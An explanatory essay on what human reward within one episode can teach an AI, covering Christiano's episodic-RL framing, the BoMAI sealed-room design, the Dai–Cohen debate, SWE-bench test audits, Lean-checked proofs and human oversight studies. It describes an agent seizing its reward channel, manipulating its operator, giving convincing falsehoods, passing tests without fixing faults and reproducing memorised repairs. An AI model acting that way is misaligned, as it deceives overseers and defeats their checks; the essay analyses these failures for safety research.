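# What human reward within one episode can and cannot teach an AI

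## How a human judgement becomes a reward

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system acts, something outside it returns a numerical score, and an algorithm adjusts the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. The first programs to play Go at expert level were trained partly this way, as are the language models behind today's chatbots. In Go, the rules of the game determine the score. No such rules exist for an essay, a legal argument or a research plan, so a person has to read the result and decide how good it is.

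The person has to give a score while it can still count for the attempt it judges, which limits how much they can check. Training on their scores favours right answers when they can tell right from wrong in that time, and answers that persuade them when they can't. It therefore matters a good deal how much useful work people can't judge in the time they have, and whether anyone can reduce that amount.

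### Episodes, policies and expected reward

The agent is the system being trained. At each step it takes an action, such as printing a paragraph, and receives an observation and a numerical reward. Its policy is the rule for choosing its next action based on everything it has seen so far. An episode is a bounded stretch of this interaction, such as a single game or conversation. In episodic reinforcement learning, the agent learns to collect as much reward as it can within each episode separately. The operator is the person who sets the task and gives the reward. When several people or models judge, each is an evaluator.

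Since chance affects how an episode goes, the agent can only aim at an expected total. If the episode has m steps with rewards r₁ to rₘ, the value of a policy π is

V(π) = E[r₁ + r₂ + … + rₘ],

the average total over all the courses the episode might take under π, each weighted by its probability. Suppose the operator gives one reward at the end, 1 for an answer they accept and 0 for an answer they reject. A policy whose answers they accept seven times in ten has a value of 0.7. If they would accept another policy's answers nine times in ten, that policy has a value of 0.9, and training will favour it. The truth of the answers does not appear in the formula. It affects the value only so far as it affects what the operator accepts.

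In *Problem: safe AI from episodic RL*, Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop the training of AI systems on human preferences, gives a standard for judging such an agent. He calls a learning algorithm competitive with a fixed policy X if, for every sequence of episodes, the algorithm's total payoff is almost as large as the payoff from using X in every episode. The gap between the two totals is the regret. If X would have earned 800 points over a thousand episodes and the algorithm earned 760, its regret is 40. "Human-level" then means competitive with the behaviour of one particular human, and the size of the regret indicates how long training takes to reach that level. Christiano also considers a stricter standard, which requires the algorithm to compete with every simple modification of itself that a human could describe and carry out.

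All of these definitions compare payoffs. An agent that is competitive with a conscientious doctor collects nearly as much reward as the doctor would have, but the definition doesn't specify how the agent earns it. Christiano considered it still an unsolved problem whether anyone could use a good algorithm for episodic reinforcement learning to build an AI that is both safe and useful.

### Boxed Myopic AI

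*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019; published in the AAAI conference proceedings in April 2020) is a purely theoretical paper that gives the clearest model of how a human judgement becomes a reward. It presents the design of an agent called Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), starting from a three-step recipe for reinforcement learning. The first step is to construct a reward signal that expresses satisfaction with the agent, the second is to design an algorithm that learns to maximise expected reward, and the third is to make sure that solving the intended task brings more reward than the agent could get in any other way.

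The third step can fail drastically. A sufficiently capable agent might seize control of the process that delivers its reward, if necessary by taking over the world and removing anyone who could interfere, and then give itself the maximum reward for the rest of its existence. BoMAI was designed to have no reason to do this.

The agent runs on a computer in a sealed room, with the operator inside. At each step it prints a text of limited length on a screen. The operator reads the text, types a reply and enters a reward between 0 and 1. The room has one door, and no information can leave while the door is shut. If the operator presses the button that opens it, the computer ends the episode before the door moves and records a reward of 0 for every remaining step. Each episode also has a time limit, and the next one begins only when an operator comes in and starts it. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter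 (2021) give a plan for such a room in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* and judge it "well within the budget of a nation or a large company".

Cohen and colleagues say the operator is there to extend the range of tasks, not to act as a guard. An automated reward-giver would be enough for simple tasks, but nobody knows how to program a reward for a good argument or a promising research agenda, so a person has to judge those.

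The argument that BoMAI is harmless depends on its being myopic, meaning that it chooses its actions only for the reward of the current episode. It cannot affect the outside world until the operator leaves. By then the episode is over and its rewards are fixed, so power over the outside world would not increase the reward that the agent is built to maximise.

The three authors point out a gap in their own argument. The agent has to learn what determines its rewards, and the hypotheses "my reward is the number the operator enters" and "my reward is the number the computer's memory ends up holding" fit past experience equally well if nobody has ever tampered with the memory. An agent that planned by the second hypothesis could gain by tricking the operator into some later interference with the memory. The authors therefore give a lower initial weight to hypotheses that need more memory to compute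 what happens during an episode. They prove that if accurate hypotheses of the harmful kind need more memory than the true one, a severe enough penalty will probably leave the agent with a harmless hypothesis in the end. Their evidence for that assumption is slight. They compared memory use across ten small simulated environments, and they do not claim that this settles the matter.

If the box works, the reward comes from a person in a room who reads text and types a number. This makes BoMAI useful for studying human reward, because once takeover is ruled out, any failure to do the task must come from the judging.

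The sealed room also keeps outside evidence from the operator. If the operator takes a proposed drug to a laboratory and learns a month later that it does not work, the reward for the proposal is already fixed. A penalty now would fall in a different episode, to which the agent gave no weight when it wrote the proposal. If the designers let late results count, the agent would again have something to gain from influencing the world outside. BoMAI's safety therefore depends on settling rewards within the episode, which also forces the operator to judge proposals before such results arrive.

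### What the theorem guarantees

BoMAI learns by weighing world-models, which are programs that predict the next observation and reward from the history so far. It starts with a weight on each program in a vast collection and revises the weights by Bayes' rule as experience comes in. At the start of an episode, it takes the most probable world-model and follows the policy that this model predicts will earn the most reward before the episode ends.

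In some episodes, a human mentor chooses every action while the agent watches. The mentor is a different person from the operator. The more the agent expects to learn from the mentor, the more likely it is to hand over control.

The central result on the agent's ability is the Human-Level Intelligence theorem. Write V(agent) and V(mentor) for the reward that each would be expected to earn in episode i, given everything that has happened up to then. Cohen and colleagues prove that, with probability 1,

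lim inf (V(agent) − V(mentor)) ≥ 0 as i → ∞.

For any margin, however small, the agent's expected reward falls short of the mentor's by more than that margin in only finitely many episodes.

The proof has three stages. The agent begins with a finite amount of uncertainty, so it has only a finite amount to learn, and the probability that it calls on the mentor falls towards zero. Once it expects to learn almost nothing more from the mentor, its predictions about the results of the mentor's actions must be nearly right. Its predictions about its own actions also become right, because it keeps seeing their results. Finally, the agent picks the policy with the highest predicted reward. The mentor's policy was among its options, so the policy it picks has a predicted reward at least as high as the mentor's. Since both predictions are nearly correct, the agent's actual expected reward cannot be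 much lower than the mentor's.

The theorem requires a strong assumption, called Prior Support, that the agent initially gives some weight to both the true world and the mentor's true policy. To guarantee this, the agent's set of hypotheses must be enormous (all computable functions would do), and the agent must simulate the entire world alongside many alternatives. Nobody could run such a program, as its inventors acknowledge. The theorem also holds only in the limit, so it doesn't quantify the regret, in Christiano's sense, that the agent accumulates along the way.

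The larger reservation is that the theorem is about reward, and the operator types the rewards. The operator is therefore part of the world that the agent learns to predict, including their blind spots, favourite theories and impatience at the end of a long session. A world-model that predicts reward perfectly also predicts perfectly what this operator will accept. If a mentor always answered honestly and earned 0.6 on average because some true answers sound unlikely, an agent that earned 0.9 with plausible falsehoods would more than satisfy the theorem.

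Cohen and colleagues call the result human-level intelligence because it holds no matter which tasks bring high reward. But the proof never refers to a particular task, so it cannot show that anyone has completed one. They also speculate that BoMAI would far surpass humans. Given enough data about cancer, they suggest, it would learn to predict the effects of treatments and could propose groundbreaking research, even if its mentor knew little about the subject. Its world-model might contain this knowledge. But the knowledge will affect what appears on the screen only if a sound proposal scores higher than every unsound one the agent could display, and the operator has to give the score before the door opens.

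Later in the same paper, in an informal discussion, they acknowledge that the agent has an incentive to supply a convincing solution, and that the reward selects for a correct one only as far as the operator can recognise correctness. They consider this failure tolerable because an agent with no aims in the outside world can deceive its operator without causing a catastrophe, and people can keep adjusting the setup until it works.

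### Dai's objection and Cohen's concession

The same point came up in 2019, when Michael Cohen asked for comments on a draft in his post *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. The computer engineer Wei Dai replied that the system seemed limited to questions whose answers the operator could correctly evaluate within a single episode. For other questions, it would return whatever sounded best to the operator. Dai allowed that very long episodes, or several people in the room, might extend this limit. He also asked Cohen what he would actually ask such a system if he had it today.

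Dai also quoted the draft's claim that the agent would go on accomplishing "whatever task we wanted", and offered a medical question as a counterexample.

Cohen conceded that the phrase was "a bit sloppy" and noted that an operator who handed out rewards at random would not get the task done. The phrase needed to be restricted to tasks "that a human operator can convert into a reward without leaving". Giving an answer that sounds plausible to the operator meets this condition, but giving the true answer to a difficult question does not.

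A task is convertible if the operator can give reward, before the episode ends, in such a way that the policy earning the most reward does the task. Turning this definition into a usable test takes some care. A plausible answer is one the operator would accept at the moment of judging, whether or not it is true. Rewording the request does not help, because if the operator scores replies to "tell me the truth" and "tell me something I will believe" in the same way, the same replies earn the most reward.

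Seeking reward could lead the agent to do something worse than aim for plausibility. Dai asked whether the agent would, in the limit, manipulate the operator's mind if that brought the maximum reward, and Cohen agreed that the design did not guarantee what would happen to the operator.

Cohen thought a good deal was still possible despite this concession. Some tasks need no human judge. A machine could read the agent's text as a sequence of amino acids, synthesise the protein, and set the reward by measuring some feature of its behaviour. A program or measurement that gives reward without human judgement is called an automatic checker. A software test suite is a more common example. For other tasks, Cohen would have had a cancer researcher enter the room to get a proposal, test it outside, and return with what they had learned.

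Christiano raised the same objection in the same discussion, but based it on competition. He wrote that such a system gives "answers that look good to a human" when its user needs good answers, and that a user who relied on it would soon fall behind in a world full of people with less restricted AI advisers. Cohen replied that safe tinkering could make the two kinds of answer converge, and admitted that he and Dai had never quite agreed about this. He and Dai came closer to agreeing on a second idea, in which two agents with opposed rewards interact with one operator.

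Dai's objection does not affect the theorem, which was about reward from the start. It refutes the informal reading of the theorem, but Cohen and colleagues kept the words "whatever task we wanted" in their introduction, some pages before their own warning about convincing solutions. In the introduction to their 2021 article, they drop the phrase and write that an agent that learns to accrue reward optimally must learn to complete any task, provided that people give high reward only according to how well it has done so. This proviso repeats Cohen's earlier condition, and their reason for doubting the scheme is still the takeover. They propose two variants of BoMAI that aim at correct solutions "instead of merely convincing solutions", but only towards the end of the article.

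### Language models, and what remains open

Developers train today's language models under looser conditions than the sealed room. The model writes a response or works through a task and receives a score, and gradient descent then makes many small changes to the model's internal numbers so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Christiano's definition of episodic reinforcement learning covers this. A person rarely enters each reward, so developers usually collect human comparisons between responses, train a second model to predict them, and use its output as a proxy reward, which is easier to obtain than the judgement they want. For code and mathematics, they often use automatic checkers. They have no proof that the resulting system maximises reward or gives weight only to the current episode, and many such systems have tools and network access that BoMAI's design ruled out. The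 theorem therefore does not apply to them, but the incentive remains, because a response still earns its score from what the evaluator, human or machine, can detect at the time.

Cohen's condition is hard to apply because it is unclear whether an operator who recognises most true answers is good enough once an agent is searching for the exceptions. Dai's two suggestions, more time and more people, could make more tasks convertible, or they could give the agent more opportunity to persuade. An opposing agent might point out what the operator would have missed, if exposing a falsehood is easier than defending one. Tests outside the room can teach the operator something between episodes, though a myopic agent gains nothing from passing them. Some tasks will remain beyond the ability of any judge or checker to assess, so whatever an agent does on them, it will have learned some other way.

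## Which tasks an operator can reward reliably

A task meets Cohen's condition only if the operator can get the evidence needed to check the work, and finish checking it, before the episode ends. The policy that earns the most reward must also do the task.

Requiring the highest-scoring policy to do the task well is much stricter than requiring scores to correlate with quality. Suppose an editor grades a thousand summaries of court judgments. The accurate ones average 0.9 and the inaccurate ones 0.3, so the grades predict accuracy well. But twenty of the inaccurate summaries contain an invented quotation from the judge, and the editor, who doesn't have the judgment at hand, gives each of these 0.95. A policy of always inventing a quotation therefore has a value of 0.95, compared with 0.9 for a policy of accuracy. The task is not convertible for this editor, despite the correlation. Because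 training searches for high scores, it can make invented quotations common even if they were rare at first.

Some scoring mistakes still leave the desired behavior with the highest reward. If a tired editor rejects a tenth of all good summaries, accurate summaries earn less reward than they should but may still earn the most. But if a half-finished job scores as much as a finished one, the reward fails because the agent gains nothing by finishing. Whether a reward works also depends on the agent, since one that can't invent a convincing quotation can't use it to fool the editor. An operator may therefore be able to reward a task reliably today but not when a more capable agent attempts it.

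### Satisfiability

Logic provides an example in which the boundary is unusually sharp. A propositional formula combines variables, each either true or false, by means of "and", "or" and "not". The satisfiability problem asks whether any choice of values makes the whole formula true. Take

(x or y) and (not x or y) and (not y or z).

Setting x to false and both y and z to true works, because y makes the first two brackets true and z makes the third true. Checking values this way takes time that grows only in proportion to the formula's length. Finding the values can be much harder. A hundred variables allow 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, and a computer that tried a billion per second would need about 40 trillion years to try them all. Good solvers avoid most of that work on many practical formulas, but nobody knows a method that is quick on every formula.

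NP is the class of yes-or-no questions in which every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check quickly, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. For satisfiability, the certificate is the list of values. An operator who gives a reward of 1 for values that work and 0 for anything else has a convertible task, because the best policy is the one that finds working values most often.

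A bare claim that no solution exists is harder to check, because showing that one combination fails doesn't rule out the others. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on the theory of AI alignment, wrote in the discussion of a post by the researcher Jessica Taylor on episodic reinforcement learning that people can train a program to search for satisfying values but can't easily train one to report whether any exist. Taylor agreed that this seemed hard to pose as an episodic problem.

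Suppose the operator gives a reward of 1 for working values and c for the answer "no solution". An agent with probability p of finding working values expects p from searching and c from saying no, so it says no whenever p is below c. If c is 1, it can say no to everything without losing reward. If c is 0, it has no reason ever to say no. If c is 0.3, it says no to every formula that it has less than a 30 per cent chance of solving, so the operator learns something about the agent's ability but very little about whether the formula has a solution.

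Kosoy also gave a case in which a solution certainly exists but nobody can find it. A one-way permutation scrambles strings so that each output comes from exactly one input, but nobody can recover that input from the output in a reasonable time. Cryptographers believe such functions exist but have not proved it. One can write a formula whose solution gives the input behind a given output. Under the payment rule above, the agent earns c for falsely answering "no solution" and almost nothing for trying to show that one exists.

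The operator can do better by demanding a reason. Consider

(x or y) and (x or not y) and (not x or y) and (not x or not y).

The first two brackets force x to be true, because y cannot be both true and false. The last two force x to be false in the same way, so no choice of values works. Each step follows a rule called resolution, which a simple program can check. Many modern solvers can write out a proof of this kind when they report that a formula has no solution. If an operator rewards "no solution" only when it comes with a valid proof, that answer becomes convertible too, provided the proof is short enough to check.

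A proof that a formula is unsatisfiable can be too long for an operator to check. Armin Haken proved in 1985 that resolution needs exponentially long proofs to refute a family of formulas which assert that n + 1 pigeons can occupy n holes without sharing. Other proof systems have short refutations of these formulas, but most complexity theorists doubt that any system has short proofs for every unsatisfiable formula. In theory, two opposing agents could help a judge with limited time settle questions beyond NP, up to those in the class PSPACE.

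According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, OpenAI announced on 26 October 2026 that it had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how slow the search must be in the worst cases of satisfiability. If the disproof is right, faster algorithms exist than most researchers expected, but some "no" answers might still have no short proof.

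### Judging and doing

Few of the tasks that people want done are formulas, but the hope is that the others resemble NP problems in that judging the work takes less effort than doing it. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) assume that, for many tasks, evaluating outcomes is easier than producing the correct behaviour. This is one of the two main assumptions behind their plan to train agents with a learned proxy reward. "Easier" could refer to labour, the number of insights required, or a formal measure such as those in complexity theory. If the assumption holds, people can train agents to do things that people cannot do themselves.

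Leike and colleagues make an exception for tasks with very few possible outcomes, such as yes-or-no questions. They argue that the assumption holds again if the user also asks for an explanation, since an explanation is typically easier to evaluate than to produce. This is true of a resolution proof, but less so of a prose explanation, in which every sentence can sound right while the argument fails.

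Even where the assumption is true, a task may not be convertible. A check that takes a month is much easier than ten years of research, but it is still far too long for a one-day episode. Leike and colleagues are also writing about evaluating outcomes in the environment. A user can wait to see whether a company makes money, whereas the operator in BoMAI's sealed room has only a business plan to evaluate.

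### Five kinds of task

*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the rewards that developers use to train reasoning models and classifies them by where the standard comes from, which may be an answer key, a model trained on human judgements, the agent's own certainty, or events in an environment. According to the survey, exact automatic checks are unavailable for creative writing, open-ended questions and complex interactions. For an operator with a deadline, when a check becomes available matters as much as whether one exists.

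| When someone can check the work | Examples | What the operator can reward |
|---|---|---|
| At once, by machine | Values for a formula; a formal proof; a protein whose behaviour an instrument measures | The task itself, if the measurement covers everything the operator wants |
| Within the episode, by a person | A short calculation; a paragraph in the operator's own language; a poem to the operator's taste | The task itself, if the operator can catch the mistakes that this agent can make |
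| Only with more time | A long proof in prose; a large program; an hour of web research | The parts that the operator has time to check |
| After later events | A proposed drug; a forecast; code that others will have to maintain | How promising the proposal looks today |
| At no time, by any agreed method | The importance of a theorem; the answer to a moral dispute | Agreement with this operator's opinion |

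Where a task falls in the table depends on exactly what the operator wants. In Cohen's protein example, the instrument might measure how tightly the protein binds to a target. If the operator wants only tight binding and the episode lasts until the reading is available, the task is convertible. If they want a medicine, the agent can earn the full reward with a protein that binds tightly but poisons the patient. The poem is the easiest case, because the operator's approval is the whole aim and there is no hidden fact for them to get wrong.

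One piece of work can also belong to several rows. For example, a machine can run a program's tests and a colleague can judge whether the code is readable, but it takes a few years to find out whether the design was good. Researchers have studied this case more closely than most.

### Test suites as judges

SWE-bench, released in 2023, is a benchmark for AI programmers. Each task gives a model a description of a fault in one of twelve open-source Python projects and the code from before the fault was repaired. The model writes a repair without seeing the tests. Some tests fail on the old code and should pass once the fault is gone, while others check that everything else still works. A repair counts as correct only if it passes them all. The tests come from the repair made by the project's own developers, who had no reason to write tests that would be fair to a different repair.

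In 2024 OpenAI tried to remove the bad tasks by having three experts review each of 1,699 problems. It kept 500, which became SWE-bench Verified. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports OpenAI's new audit of 138 of these problems, which its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found material defects in 59.4 per cent. In 35.5 per cent, a solution could pass only if it matched implementation details the task left open, and in 18.8 per cent the tests covered functions the description never requested.

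In one of the defective tasks, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`. The description doesn't mention that name, so a correct repair that gives its function another name fails immediately. In another, the tests cover three faults that the original developers fixed together, but the description mentions only one.

OpenAI picked problems that its model often failed, so the percentage doesn't apply to the other 362. Even if all of those are sound, about 82 of the 500 problems (16 per cent) are defective, although experts had already cleaned the set.

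An overly strict test withholds credit from good work and also changes which policy earns the most reward. If the test requires a particular name, a correct repair that uses a different but sensible name earns nothing, and the surest way to produce the required name is to have seen the original repair. OpenAI found signs that models had seen original repairs. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had considered almost impossible, and its written reasoning for one of them referred to the release of the Django web framework that introduced a parameter the task didn't mention. OpenAI also probed models from three companies, including itself, and got each model to reproduce the original repair or exact details of the description for some tasks.

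OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks, which AI agents then investigated under a researcher's supervision. The agents classified 200 as broken, or 27.4 per cent of the whole set. Software engineers, working five to a task, classified 249 as broken, or 34.1 per cent. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of the full set, puts the share of unsolvable tasks at 15 to 24 per cent. Unsolvable tasks are a narrower category than broken tasks, which also include those that are too easy to pass.

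When the tests check too little, an incomplete repair passes. For 9.4 per cent of the benchmark's tasks, this fault was the engineers' most common label; in the AI-assisted review, the figure was 4.1 per cent. It is the more serious fault in a reward, because a policy that leaves a repair incomplete earns as much as one that finishes it.

The scores suggest that models were passing many broken tasks. The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. If 27.4 per cent of the tasks are broken, only 72.6 per cent are sound, so at least 7.7 points of the top score must come from broken tasks. Using the engineers' count of broken tasks, the figure is at least 14.4 points. Incomplete repairs probably account for some of this, and copying may account for more. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that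 some models took solutions from the projects' commit histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

These audits covered tests used to evaluate finished models, so they do not measure what happens when developers train on faulty tests. But an agent trained on the audited tests could earn reward for guessing names and for leaving work unfinished.

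Even fair tests may cover only part of what a project needs. METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, studied this in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). Four maintainers of three projects, who decide what goes into them, reviewed 296 AI-written repairs without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. They would have rejected roughly half of the repairs that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their judgements. Many of their complaints were about style and the project's conventions, but other repairs had passed the tests without fixing the fault, or had broken something else.

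METR made the adjustment by including 47 human repairs that the projects had accepted years earlier. The maintainers accepted only 68 per cent of these, so a model whose repairs they accepted 34 per cent of the time received an adjusted score of 50. On this scale, the maintainers' acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below the rate at which repairs passed the tests. The 68 per cent is also a reason for caution about human judges, since these were experts reviewing code in their own projects.

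The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, which had one attempt each, while human contributors usually revise their work after a review. METR also expects that better prompting would remove many of the objections. The newest model in the study was Claude 4.5 Sonnet, from 2025. These limits don't affect the narrower point that a model could pass the tests without fixing the fault.

METR found little sign of the overly strict tests that OpenAI reported. Its maintainers reviewed 31 failed repairs across 27 problems and found only one problem whose tests had rejected valid work. The two findings are compatible because OpenAI examined problems that a strong model kept failing and asked whether their tests could reject a correct solution, while METR examined particular repairs, many of which were wrong.

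### Proofs with and without a machine check

Mathematical proofs can be checked more strictly. When a proof is written in Lean, a programming language for proofs, a program checks every step. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from an unpublished model, which it had given about 4,000 problems. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI grouped the manuscripts into 372 families of related results and warned that some manuscripts without a Lean version could contain problems. About 42 per cent of the main results had a Lean version, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*, and someone has to read the argument to check the others.

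Readers soon found mistakes, and OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts in less than 24 hours, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated one paper's argument and affected two related papers, and the company revised fourteen others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but he also expects some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the majority that have no Lean check, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

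We can't infer the error rate from the early withdrawals, because experts usually need months or years to accept a major result, as International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* points out. When OpenAI presented its model's attempts at ten research problems in *Our First Proof submissions* (February 2026), it wrote that correctness was hard to establish without expert review.

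Whether a theorem is convertible therefore depends on the form in which the operator asks for the proof. If they choose a formal statement and reward only Lean code that proves it, the AI's best policy is to prove it. If they ask for prose and have an afternoon to read forty pages, they will reward any proof in which they find no mistake, even if it contains one.

Writing the formal version can take a great deal of work. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* describes an 18-page proof by an OpenAI model that became 1.2 million lines of Lean, mainly because it relied on a deep result that nobody had yet formalised. Models now do much of this work themselves. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the model that found the arguments also formalised each of them. OpenAI reported that its proposed solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous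 question about the equations of fluid motion, took 88 hours of work, and that formalising and verifying it took only 17, according to Mint.

A Lean check verifies only the code, which may not match the proof in the paper. For that solution, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the two did not correspond, Hindustan Times reports. Hansen thinks the code solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. But an operator who read the paper and relied on Lean to check the proof would have read an argument that Lean had not checked. Someone must also confirm that the formal statement matches the original question. This usually takes much less time than checking the proof, but it's essential because an agent that could choose the statement itself could earn its reward by proving something trivial.

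Lean does not check whether a result is new or valuable. According to Infobae, several mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI had thought of some of the more specialised questions, and suggested that the model had posed them itself. If a model poses its own questions, a reward for accepted proofs would give it no reason to prefer an important question to an easy one.

### People checking an agent's work

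Most office work has no equivalent of Lean, so a person reads the answer and perhaps a record of how the agent reached it. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works in three studies, each with twelve employees of a large technology firm. The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and shows a written trace of its steps alongside screenshots.

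In the first study, participants ran tasks with the agent and could intervene at any time. Of the completed attempts, one in nine went wrong when the task was to put a pizza in an online shopping cart, and five in ten when it was to list all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site. Participants also asked how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium, and ten of the twelve answers were wrong. In six of these runs, the agent couldn't find the youth price and made an estimate. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the correct answer.

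The recipe task has the same asymmetry as satisfiability. Anyone can open a recipe and see that it is an appetiser with tuna, but to confirm that the list is complete they would have to search the site again. A participant in a later study complained that they could check particular facts but had to trust that the agent's search had been thorough.

In the second study, participants judged finished answers using three kinds of summary that the researchers had made by hand. One was a flowchart of the agent's steps, another was a short text with links to the supporting screenshots, and the third was a specification that listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made. Participants recognised 39 per cent of the wrong answers as wrong with the flowchart, 52 per cent with the linked text and 65 per cent with the specification. They also took longer with the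 specification, about 525 seconds per task compared with 390 for either of the others. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had looked reasonable. The percentages are only a rough guide, because each kind of summary was used with different tasks.

The third study was better controlled. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half of them wrong. They used the ordinary display for four answers and an improved display, built around the specification, for the other four. They could browse the web freely and had about five minutes per answer. Their accuracy was 73 per cent (35 of 48 judgements) with the ordinary display and 77 per cent (37 of 48) with the improved one. When they correctly rejected an answer, they took about 230 seconds with the improved display instead of 271, though with so few people this could be chance. Their confidence in the wrong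 answers they accepted was 3.6 on a seven-point scale with the ordinary display and 4.8 with the improved one.

The averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues publish also imply, though the paper does not say so, that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. The small gain in accuracy therefore came entirely from right answers, of which participants rejected two with the ordinary display and none with the new one. The new display helped people recognise good work, and perhaps work faster, but it did not help them catch more of the agent's mistakes.

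If these judgements had been rewards, with 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, right answers would have received 0.92 on average with the ordinary display and wrong answers 0.46, so reward would have tracked correctness fairly well. But the wrong answers were ordinary mistakes by an agent that hadn't been trained on these participants' verdicts. If an agent learned to make only the mistakes that people accept, its wrong answers could get as much reward as its right ones.

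## True answers and plausible answers

### How training selects an answer

An operator can judge most answers correctly and still train an agent to give a false one. Suppose an agent can give any of 100 answers to a question. Fifty are true, though they differ in wording and argument, and the operator accepts each of these 90 per cent of the time. The other fifty are false, and the operator accepts them 10 per cent of the time on average. But one of them is so well argued that the operator always accepts it.

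While the agent picks answers at random, the operator accepts about 45 true answers and 5 false ones for every 100 given, so 90 per cent of the answers they accept are true and 90 per cent of their verdicts are right. But a policy of always giving the well-argued false answer has a value of 1, compared with 0.9 for a policy of giving true answers.

A simple training method shows how the agent gets from one policy to the other. In each round, the developer collects a large batch of answers, discards those the operator rejected, and trains the agent to give answers in the proportions that remain. After n rounds, the fifty true answers have a combined weight of 50 × 0.9ⁿ, while the well-argued false answer still has a weight of 1. The other false answers almost disappear within a few rounds.

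This works well at first. True answers make up 90 per cent of the agent's output after one round and 97 per cent after three. Their share then falls to less than half by round 38 and about one in 750 by round 100. The acceptance rate rises in every round, so the operator's records show steady improvement. Researchers call the later stage, when reward still rises but quality falls, over-optimisation.

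The operator's average accuracy gives no protection because it is measured on the answers the agent gave before training, and training changes which answers the agent gives. Suppose the operator learns to reject the 49 ordinary false answers every time. The operator's accuracy rises from 90 to 94 per cent, but the agent still learns to give the one false answer that the operator always accepts. The outcome depends on the most convincing false answer the agent can find, however rare it is.

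The operator can reward the well-argued false answer only if the agent gives it during training. If the agent would give it once in a million attempts and training lasts for ten thousand, the operator will probably never see it.

Telling the truth still earns more reward when the operator accepts the true answer more often than any false answer the agent can find. In the example, the operator could achieve this by learning to reject the well-argued false answer at least one time in five. If they instead learned to accept every true answer, both policies would earn 1, and the agent would have no reward-based reason to prefer the truth. The agent must also be able to work out the true answer. If it can do so only half the time, and gets nothing for admitting that it doesn't know the rest of the time, honesty earns 0.45 on average. A falsehood that the operator accepts half the time earns 0.5.

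An operator might accept a falsehood because they lack the knowledge to judge it, because they can't see the evidence against it, or because the agent talks them into it. These causes often occur together but call for different remedies.

### What the agent knows and the operator doesn't

More education helps an operator only if it covers what the agent knows about the answer. Christiano calls this difficulty the informed oversight problem. An overseer has to reward an action when the agent may know something important about it that the overseer doesn't, even if the overseer is generally more capable. For example, an agent asked for an original picture could copy an obscure painting, and a critic who had never seen the painting would reward the copy as original. Similarly, an overseer could watch all the data passing through a computer network and still not know whether the agent guarding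 the network had let an intruder in.

Dai asked why the overseer couldn't give a low score to any action they didn't understand. Christiano replied that some actions work for reasons that are very hard to discover. For example, an agent with long experience of a machine might learn that a certain setting prevents breakdowns, though nobody could say why. An overseer who penalised every such action would lose much of the agent's usefulness. Every action also has some consequences that the overseer doesn't understand, so it is unclear which actions the rule would permit.

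Dai also suggested that the agent could explain its reasons. Like the explanations Leike and colleagues proposed, these help only if the overseer can check them.

Informed oversight requires the overseer to know only what the agent knows. Christiano had some hope that this was achievable if the overseer were more capable than the agent and could see some of its reasoning. An agent that knew its picture was a copy could not then hide this from the overseer.

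Dai doubted that this would be enough, because training can exploit a weakness in the overseer's judgement that the agent knows nothing about. The agent may follow a line of thought that isn't aimed at fooling anyone but happens to produce an answer the overseer overrates. Training then reinforces that line of thought because the answer scores well. An overseer who inspected the agent's reasoning would find no plan to deceive. The overseer might compare saved versions of the agent and retrain it from a point before the flaw appeared, but would first have to recognise the flaw.

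### Evidence the operator cannot see

Even an operator who knows the subject well can misjudge what happened if they see only part of it. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) call this situation partial observability, and in *When Your AIs Deceive You* they analyse it for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual name for training on human judgements.

Consider an agent that installs software for an operator who reads only the log. Let J be the average true value of a policy's work, and J_obs the average value it seems to have to someone who sees only the log. The two differ because some bad work looks good, which produces an average overestimate E⁺, and some good work looks bad, which produces an average underestimate E⁻. Therefore

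J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻.

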